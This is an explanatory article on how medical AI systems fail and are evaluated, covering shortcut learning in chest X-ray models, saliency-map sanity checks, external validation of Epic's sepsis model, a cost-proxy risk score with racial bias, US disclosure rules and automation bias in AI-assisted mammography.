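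The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. Part of the gap between Mount Sinai and the NIH may come from labelling, since the Mount Sinai labels counted cases as pneumonia even when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. The pattern across the five sets is still hard to explain without a shortcut.

Training and testing at a single hospital might not solve the problem. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues later learned that the two departments used different brands of scanner and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

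### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published deep networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays very accurately. Many had trained their networks on images of COVID-19 patients from one collection and images of other people from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes this as near worst-case confounding, because any consistent difference between the collections predicts the disease perfectly. Janizek explained in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such confounding lets a system "learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

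DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a detector with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH X-rays from before the pandemic. They trained a second detector on two collections from the region of Valencia in Spain, expecting fewer shortcuts because the images came from more similar sources. They report AUCs of about 0.99 for both detectors on new X-rays from their own sources. When they tested each detector on the other's data, the AUCs fell to between 0.70 and 0.76, losing roughly half of the lead over guessing. The results were no better with simpler models, or when they counted only patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease that a radiologist could see.

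Heatmaps for these COVID-19 detectors sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left–right markers, the edges of the image and arrows drawn on it. To check whether the markers mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and one of a person without the disease. The detector's output for the second X-ray rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, or from about one chance in a million of COVID-19 to an even chance. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect.

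The drop in performance at outside hospitals may understate the problem, because some shortcuts work there too. Networks can identify a patient's sex from an X-ray, even at hospitals they were not trained on. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the training and outside hospitals, a detector could use sex as a shortcut and still do well in the outside test. Zech and colleagues describe another shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the air, so a model meant to detect collapsed lungs can learn to detect the tube instead. It might pass tests at many hospitals and then miss patients in an emergency department who do not have a tube yet. As with asthma in the pneumonia records, the data reflect what doctors had already done.

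Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that can each detect only one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If one of them can separate COVID-19 patients from other people, the dataset contains that shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had compiled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain shortcuts that none of the networks were built to detect.

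A model's performance can also fall within the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on X-rays from one institution. On a second set from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer, its AUC was 0.67. The drop alone does not prove that the model used a shortcut, since the disease and its treatment also changed during that time.

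The COVID-19 detectors probably did little direct harm. According to Imaging Technology News, several hospitals installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors had a laboratory test and hospitals fear liability. That fear may have protected patients, since the published accuracy figures would not have discouraged hospitals from using the models.

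### Whether pretraining removes shortcuts

Developers often take a network already trained on a very large collection of images and train it further on their own data. This pretraining may explain why the deep network ignored the horse tag. The network was first trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs whose categories include zebras and sorrel horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that it therefore already had reliable ways of recognising such animals.

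The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks learned shortcuts even though they had been pretrained on ImageNet. Everyday photographs can teach a network much more about horses than about diseased lungs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that very large models can be more prone to shortcuts, because they can memorise the few training examples that the shortcut gets wrong. It also warns that large datasets gathered automatically from the web can introduce accidental patterns.

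### Testing the heatmaps themselves

A heatmap can look convincing and still reveal little about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing heatmaps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and checking whether the heatmap changes. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot be showing what the trained network learned.

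Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their heatmaps barely changed even after the researchers had randomised every layer. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Two other methods gave mixed results. One of them multiplies each input by its gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with that input. After the researchers had randomised several layers, its heatmap of a bird still showed the bird's outline. The positive and negative scores were scrambled, but a person looking at the heatmap could easily have missed the difference.

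In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize which label went with which image. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The researchers compare such methods to an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using any model. The outlines often fall on the object, the part of the picture people expect a good classifier to use.

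These results also bear on the horse study. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a basic form of relevance propagation gives the same scores as input times gradient in some networks. The small network above is one of them. At (1, 2) its gradients are −3 and 3, and multiplying them by the inputs gives −3 and 6 again. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different version of the rule for their deep network. In both the horse and the COVID-19 studies, however, the strongest evidence came from editing the images, because moving a tag or a marker shows its effect on the output even if the heatmap that suggested the experiment was unreliable.

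*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the randomisation test's results depend on the images and the task. If a picture contains only one object, heatmaps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. The paper's version of the test therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. The paper also points out that, in general, nobody knows what the correct heatmap should look like.

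Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image classifier, found that the heatmaps changed greatly when the weights were randomised, and took this as a sign that the heatmaps show what the model uses. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still highlight parts of the image the model doesn't use.

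Even an accurate heatmap shows only which parts of an image the model used, not what it detected there. Location works well for identifying a tag in a corner as a shortcut, but a shortcut such as sharpness or contrast can be spread over the whole image, including the lungs. A radiologist who saw the lungs highlighted would probably conclude that the model had found disease there.

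## Hospital risk scores adopted before outside testing

Hospitals seem to have made little use of the COVID-19 detectors, but the Epic Sepsis Model was already running in hundreds of US hospitals in 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent test. The model had missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis at Michigan's own hospital.

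Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the organs begin to fail. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in hospital has it, and doctors often cannot be sure a patient is developing it. Epic Systems sells the electronic health record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released a sepsis model, trained on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, that gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts staff.

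### A readable formula that outsiders could not read

Version 1 of the model is a penalised logistic regression, a variant of the readable method from the pneumonia project. The penalty applies during training, which looks for the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (total size of the weights)

where λ is a number that controls how heavily large weights count. A feature keeps a large weight only if that weight lowers the error by more than it raises the penalty, so the model is less likely to fit accidents in the data. The result is still a list of features and weights, which a doctor could read much as the pneumonia researchers read the weight on asthma.

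Epic's sepsis model was opaque to outsiders because it was proprietary. Epic disputed this. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and inputs, and that a website for customers had accuracy figures. If so, staff at every hospital that used the model could have examined it, but independent researchers and patients could not.

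But a hospital could not have learned from the formula alone how well the model worked on its patients. Finding that out requires external validation, in which people other than the developer test the model on data from places or times the developer did not use. They can do this without the formula if they have the scores and a record of what happened to the patients.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* relays a *Wired* account of how Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, came to examine Epic's model. Michigan's health system had asked him to chair a group overseeing its use of machine learning. He became curious about companies that disclosed little about their models, and Michigan already had a licence for Epic's.

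### What the Michigan researchers found

Singh and colleagues compared the scores from 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019 with the patients' outcomes. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's documents.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged hospitalisations that involved sepsis, was 843/6,971, or 12%.

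A warning is most useful for patients whom doctors would otherwise treat too late. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics within three hours of its onset. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis it missed, about 40%, or roughly 680, had also not received timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the roughly 870 patients whom doctors were slow to treat. If staff had re-examined a patient every time the score passed the threshold, they would have needed 109 examinations to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next four hours.

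### How a model can echo the doctor

Singh traced much of the gap between the two AUCs to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained this way learns to predict the sepsis that doctors recognise, at the time they recognise it. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides had measured different things.

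The model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose the model puts a patient's log odds of sepsis at −4, a risk of about 2%, and its weight on an antibiotic order is 2.5 (both numbers are invented). At 10:00 a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. At 10:15 the log odds are −1.5 and the risk is 18%, although nothing in the patient's body has changed. If the hospital later bills for sepsis, a test that includes the 10:15 score will count it as a success, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

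Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could rely on a sign that clinicians already suspected an infection. X-ray models for collapsed lungs had the same problem with chest tubes, which are used to treat the condition. But a reader of the sepsis model's formula could have spotted the cause, because antibiotic orders would have been listed among the inputs with a weight beside them. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) names this input as one likely reason why version 1 did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own.

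### Epic's reply

Epic argued that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also claimed customers had "complete transparency" and pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might have missed.

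A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would still have missed the same 1,709 patients and probably more. It would not have changed the AUC, which measures only how well the score ranks patients.

Epic's better evidence came from a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Survival is a more important measure than AUC, but an association can't separate the model's effect from that of anything else the hospital changed at the time, such as extra training for nurses. The model may still have prompted better care despite being a poor predictor.

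Michigan may also have been an unfavourable place to test the model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which looked for reasons the model's performance varied. Across the published outside tests, version 1's AUC has ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.84. A hospital could not have known where in that range the model would fall without running its own test.

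### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. It also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of failing organs around the time of a suspected infection. Hospitals can train the model further on their own records.

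Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had trained it on local data. Epic's own AUCs, which its staff gave the researchers in a video call, ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. The researchers found 0.82 to 0.92. For each system they set the threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis per 1,000 | AUC | Threshold score | Positive predictive value |
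|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 41 | 0.82 | 14 | 0.13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 0.85 | 29 | 0.26 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 35 | 0.90 | 37 | 0.25 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 18 | 0.92 | 35 | 0.20 |

On the same encounters, version 1, a simpler model whose formula a person could read, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse at every site. The comparison does not isolate the effect of complexity, because Epic had also changed the definition of sepsis and added local training.

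Of every 1,000 patients at Michigan, 41 developed sepsis. The model caught 60% of them, or about 25, and missed 16. It raised a false alarm for 17% of the other 959, or about 163. Staff therefore had 188 flagged patients to examine, and the positive predictive value was 25/188, or 0.13.

Most of the alarms were false because sepsis was rare. If the same model, with the same error rates, were used on a ward where 200 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, it would identify 120 of them and raise 136 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 0.47. Rarity also explains why MetroHealth had the highest AUC in the table but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon.

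The 41 patients do not include some of the sickest. On Epic's advice, the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Including them lowers the share of cases the model warned of in advance from 60% to about 42%, although there was little time to warn anyone about a patient who arrived with sepsis.

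It is less clear whether version 2 still reflects what doctors already suspect. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores recorded before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Removing scores recorded after cultures and antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3, but removing those recorded after the first lactate order cut the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

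Neither check can fully separate the model's performance from the doctors' decisions, because Sepsis-3 as these studies applied it counts only patients for whom someone ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated would be counted as not having it. An alert might also prompt a doctor to place those orders, turning a false alarm into a recorded case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues considered this and found that recorded sepsis had not risen after version 2 went live, so a large effect from alerts is unlikely.

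According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used version 1, four years after the Michigan study.

### The same scores, an AUC of 0.86 or 0.62

The AUC of a model that produces a score every 15 minutes depends on what testers count as one prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals and found an AUC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

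The per-patient method uses one score for each hospitalisation. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for anyone else it takes the highest score of the stay. Suppose a patient gets false alerts on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, then a fourth alert on Friday shortly before developing sepsis. The per-patient method counts one correct prediction and ignores the three false ones, although a nurse had to respond to all four. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had fewer chances to raise a false alarm about them.

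The per-prediction method checks each hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. By this measure there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 when counted by patient. Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for a while after the first, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later alerts when sepsis was close.

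An AUC of 0.62 is low compared with the results of other studies. Tuttle and colleagues tested the general version of the model, without local training, while Dutta and colleagues found a per-prediction AUC of 0.84 for a locally trained version. The per-patient figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, and the per-prediction figure is more relevant to a hospital that expects a nurse to answer each alert.

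A score's measured accuracy also depends on which patients are included and how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues found AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for the same scores under three standard definitions of sepsis. Two thirds of their 198,494 encounters were emergency visits by patients who then went home, most of whom are easy to rank as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all encounters. A company could honestly quote any of these figures, and a hospital that saw only the highest would expect too much of the score.

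### A score that predicted cost

The sepsis model used a bill for sepsis as its proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quantity that matters. Another commercial program, which affected millions of patients, used the cost of care as a proxy for illness. Health systems relied on its scores to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

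The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sick people tend to cost more, so cost seems a reasonable guide to who needs help. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because Black patients had less access to care.

Suppose annual spending averages $4,000 per chronic illness for White patients and $3,000 for Black patients, and the program offers help to anyone with a predicted cost of $12,000 or more. A White patient then qualifies with three illnesses, while a Black patient needs four. This can happen without any data on race, since a record of past spending is enough. Better predictions would not help, because every prediction in this example is already exactly right.

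Black patients made up 17.7% of those the program selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise that share to 46.5%.

The kind of test that exposed the sepsis model could have missed the problem with this program, because its predicted costs agreed well with actual costs. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem because they knew what the program predicted and had patients' medical records as well as their scores. This let them compare signs of uncontrolled illness in Black and White patients with equal scores.

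Reading the program's formula might not have revealed the bias, because a positive weight on past hospital visits looks sensible whether a model predicts illness or cost. The useful fact was that the program predicted cost. As with the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, the model's predictions were correct for one question but dangerous when used to answer another.

Replacing the target is difficult. A program that predicted the number of diagnosed illnesses would come closer to measuring need, but patients must see a doctor to be diagnosed, so unequal access could distort that measure as well. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude more broadly that convenient proxies can cause bias even when they seem effective.

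### Why hospitals did not check

Hospitals could adopt the sepsis model with little effort because Epic had built it into software they already used. Researchers had developed many other sepsis models, but few hospitals had adopted them. Hospitals also wanted a warning system, since federal agencies judge them on sepsis and international guidelines strongly recommend screening for it. The Michigan researchers blamed the model's spread on its "ease of integration" and loose federal regulation.

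Testing a sepsis model took more work than installing it. A hospital needed data scientists who could extract months of scores, choose a definition of sepsis and check the scores against which patients met it, and no federal rule required the hospital to employ them. An editorial published with the Michigan study urged health systems to support these data scientists, just as they support the clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients.

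Hospitals got their performance figures from Epic. The Michigan researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents" behind the growing use of proprietary models. A hospital that read those documents would have seen an AUC of at least 0.76 and had little reason to doubt it. Singh argued that Epic deserved extra scrutiny because it controls access to the record system and sells its own models there, but credited the company with letting hospitals run models made by others.

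Version 2 is much harder to read than version 1, but several health systems have tested it. Mass General Brigham ran it silently for months before considering whether to show its scores to doctors. These tests suggest that more complex models don't present the "insurmountable barriers" to local testing that the editorial predicted they might. Complexity makes it harder to work out why a model fails, but has little effect on whether a hospital can count its failures.

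When the sepsis model performed poorly, it was unclear who should answer for it. Epic held hospitals responsible for tuning the model, while hospitals had relied on Epic's figures. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) cites the sepsis model and the cost score as examples of an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody has clearly assigned the work of validating, monitoring and correcting a system. Agyei points out that applicable law still exists in such cases. Epic eventually corrected several faults that outside researchers had identified, but by then hospitals had used version 1 on patients for about four years.

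### US disclosure rules in 2026

Since January 2025, US rules have required developers of certified health record software to disclose details of the predictive tools they supply with it. These "model cards" cover 31 items, including the tool's developer, funding source, purpose, training data and performance. The HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) includes the tool's output and unsuitable uses among these items, and states that users must be able to get the information in plain language.

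The government is now withdrawing the requirement. On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that runs the certification programme, released a final rule called HTI-5. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the rule removes both the model cards and a related duty to manage the tools' risks. It takes effect on 28 December, so the old requirements still applied in early December.

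In proposing to remove the model cards, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened them, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for an existing rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments on the cards opposed removing them. The California Department of Justice (2026) called the proposal "a step backwards for accountability". Some commenters argued that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, so it mattered little how many doctors read them at the bedside.

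That argument fits both cases. A buyer who saw "predicted cost" on a card for a program meant to find sick patients could have asked, before installing it, whether cost was a good measure of sickness. A card for the sepsis model would have helped less, because it might only have listed Epic's AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. But if the card had described the training data and mentioned billing codes and antibiotic orders, a careful hospital would have had a reason to run its own test.

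Many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves the discrimination rule as their only federal safeguard. That rule could apply to a program like the cost score, but it would do little about one that misses sepsis equally often in all groups of patients. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the information on the cards will have to negotiate for it in its contract with the developer.

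## Radiologists who read mammograms with AI

A radiologist can check an AI suggestion about a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, against the image itself, whereas a nurse who receives a sepsis score has no easy way to tell whether it is right. Radiologists can therefore catch the AI's mistakes without knowing how it works, provided they study the image as carefully as they did before they had the AI. Several experiments suggest that they often study it less carefully.

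### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 suggestions incorrect.

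| Readers | Number of readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The averages also imply that inexperienced readers, who rejected some correct suggestions and accepted many wrong ones, got about 25 of the last 40 mammograms right. Copying every suggestion would have got 28 right.

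The radiologists never read mammograms without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging, so the drop from 80% to 20% combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the help of right ones. A simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals did measure accuracy without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong AI advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were with no AI advice.

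*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from 2026, adds that Dratsch and colleagues measured reactions to supposed AI advice, not to a working product. A hospital would also be unlikely to buy a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. But those errors gave the readers more chances to become suspicious than a more accurate system would.

In an eye-tracking study, the share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also looked at these cases less often and for less time, which may help explain the drop.

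*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience gave better protection. Nine readers searched brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

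### Why people check less

Automation bias can look like laziness, but checking less is often a sensible response to an accurate system. A check is worth making when

(chance the AI is wrong) × (chance the check finds the error) × (harm prevented) > cost of the check

Each correct suggestion gives the reader a reason to lower the first number, while the cost of checking stays the same.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 1 case in 100, and a radiologist double-checks 20% of its suggestions, chosen at random. Over 10,000 cases, the AI makes 100 errors. The radiologist makes 2,000 checks, which catch 20 errors if every check works, and the other 80 go undetected. At two minutes a check, the radiologist spends 200 minutes for each error caught, and 100 checks in a row have a 37% chance of finding nothing. If an update cuts the AI's error rate to 1 in 1,000, the radiologist will spend more than 33 hours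 for each error caught, although a missed cancer will do as much harm as before.

Checking can also introduce errors. If the radiologist wrongly overrules 1 in 100 of the 1,980 correct suggestions they check, that adds about 20 errors and cancels the benefit.

The radiologist is also likely to overrate the AI. The 80 undetected errors look like correct answers until the patients fall ill, perhaps two years later and under another doctor's care. A radiologist who counted only the 20 known errors would put the error rate at 1 in 500.

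Radiologists can catch more errors by choosing which cases to check than by checking at random. If 70 of the 100 errors are among the 20% of cases that the AI scores as most doubtful, the same 2,000 checks could catch those 70. Catching as many at random would take 7,000 checks.

### The Swedish screening trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used scores from Transpara, a commercial AI system, to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or the usual double reading.

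Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Each mammogram with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, went to two radiologists, and nearly all the others went to one. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots on the image, but the software hid these marks at first, and the radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their own reading.

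| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and raised only seven more false alarms. They did not always follow the software's flags. It marked about 1% of mammograms as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were supposed to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

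Hernström and colleagues even hoped the scores would influence the readers. Radiologists may search a mammogram harder if they know it belongs to a high-risk group, and raise fewer false alarms if they know it is low-risk. The gain in cancers found rose from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial. The researchers think this rise may be partly because the radiologists came to trust the AI more as further tests confirmed its findings. That growing trust would do harm if the AI began to make mistakes.

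Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between two screenings, or within two years of the last one, because screening missed them or they were still too small to see. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported them as the trial's main outcome. The rates work out at about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) described this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was acceptably safe by this measure but not that it was better.

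Sensitivity, the share of these cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with AI. It was 80.5% (338 of 420) with AI and 73.8% (262 of 355) without.

Finding 76 more cancers at screening led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. The next screening might have found some of them at a later stage, and others might never have harmed the patient. Most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts. Early detection is therefore the likelier explanation for most of the extra cancers, though the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

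### Using a system that nobody can explain

None of these results depend on knowing how Transpara recognises cancer. Outside researchers could not have examined it because its proprietary source code is not available to them. Women were assigned to AI-supported reading at random, so the groups should differ only in how radiologists read their mammograms, apart from random variation that the statistics account for. The study that linked the Epic sepsis system to fewer deaths lacked random assignment, so other changes at the hospital could have affected its result.

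The trial also tested the radiologists together with the AI. If the radiologists had overlooked cancers because they relied too heavily on low scores, those cancers would have appeared later as interval cancers in the AI group. So would cancers missed because the AI used a shortcut that had made it look accurate on old images. London prefers this kind of evidence to explanations.

The result applies to the whole procedure, including the hidden marks and the second readings. MASAI did not test showing the marks from the start or using the software in place of a radiologist.

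Even a trial of this size can miss rare failures. If a fault in the AI made radiologists miss one extra cancer in every 10,000 women, the AI group would have had about five more interval cancers. Nobody would have noticed, because chance can easily change a count of 82 by nine. In a programme screening a million women, the same fault would lead them to miss 100 more cancers.

Radiologists may be more likely to miss invasive lobular cancer when they read with AI. This cancer can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 cases in the AI group and 40 in the other group, although they found more cancers of other types with AI. The difference may well be due to chance, and an earlier study did not find that AI gives these cancers low scores.

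Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the results may not carry over to other settings. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and it recorded no data on ethnicity. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes some evidence from elsewhere, including a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram and the detection rate was 13.8% higher with AI.

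Software also changes faster than researchers can run trials. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and version 2.1 had been available to clinics for more than a year when the trial's interval-cancer results came out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 117,709 past mammograms from Norway. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5%. Both versions gave a score of 10 to about 45% of 200 interval cancers.

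The update was an improvement on average, but 35 of the 937 cancers dropped from a score of 10 to a lower one. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read those mammograms instead of two. Another 81 cancers rose from a lower score to 10. A clinic that installed the update would probably find more cancers, but it might also miss some that the old version would have sent to two readers. Testing on past mammograms cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

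### Whether explanations help

Dratsch suggested safeguards against automation bias, according to RSNA, including showing how confident the AI is, teaching users how it reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Explanations appeal because they seem to let radiologists judge the AI's reasoning as well as its answer.

The evidence for explaining an AI's output to its users is mixed at best. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that visual or written explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the mammogram experiment, the supposed AI displayed a heatmap, and the readers' accuracy still fell sharply when its suggestions were wrong. The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it doesn't show that the heatmap did harm.

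How an AI's explanation fails can depend on the mistake. If the AI misses a cancer, it marks nothing, and the unmarked image may reassure the reader. If it raises a false alarm, it may mark something that does look suspicious. In the aneurysm study, one false alarm marked an infundibulum, a harmless widening where a small artery branches off. Inexperienced readers who looked there would have seen something that resembled an aneurysm.

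The marks in MASAI are a more encouraging example. They showed the radiologist where to look, which made them easy to check, and they appeared after the radiologist had studied the image. The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify, so an explanation probably helps most when it makes checking easier. But MASAI can't show how much the marks contributed, because the AI group also had the risk scores and a different system of readings.

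### Doctors who use language models

A language model can give a doctor a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that such confident prose makes automation bias more likely, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

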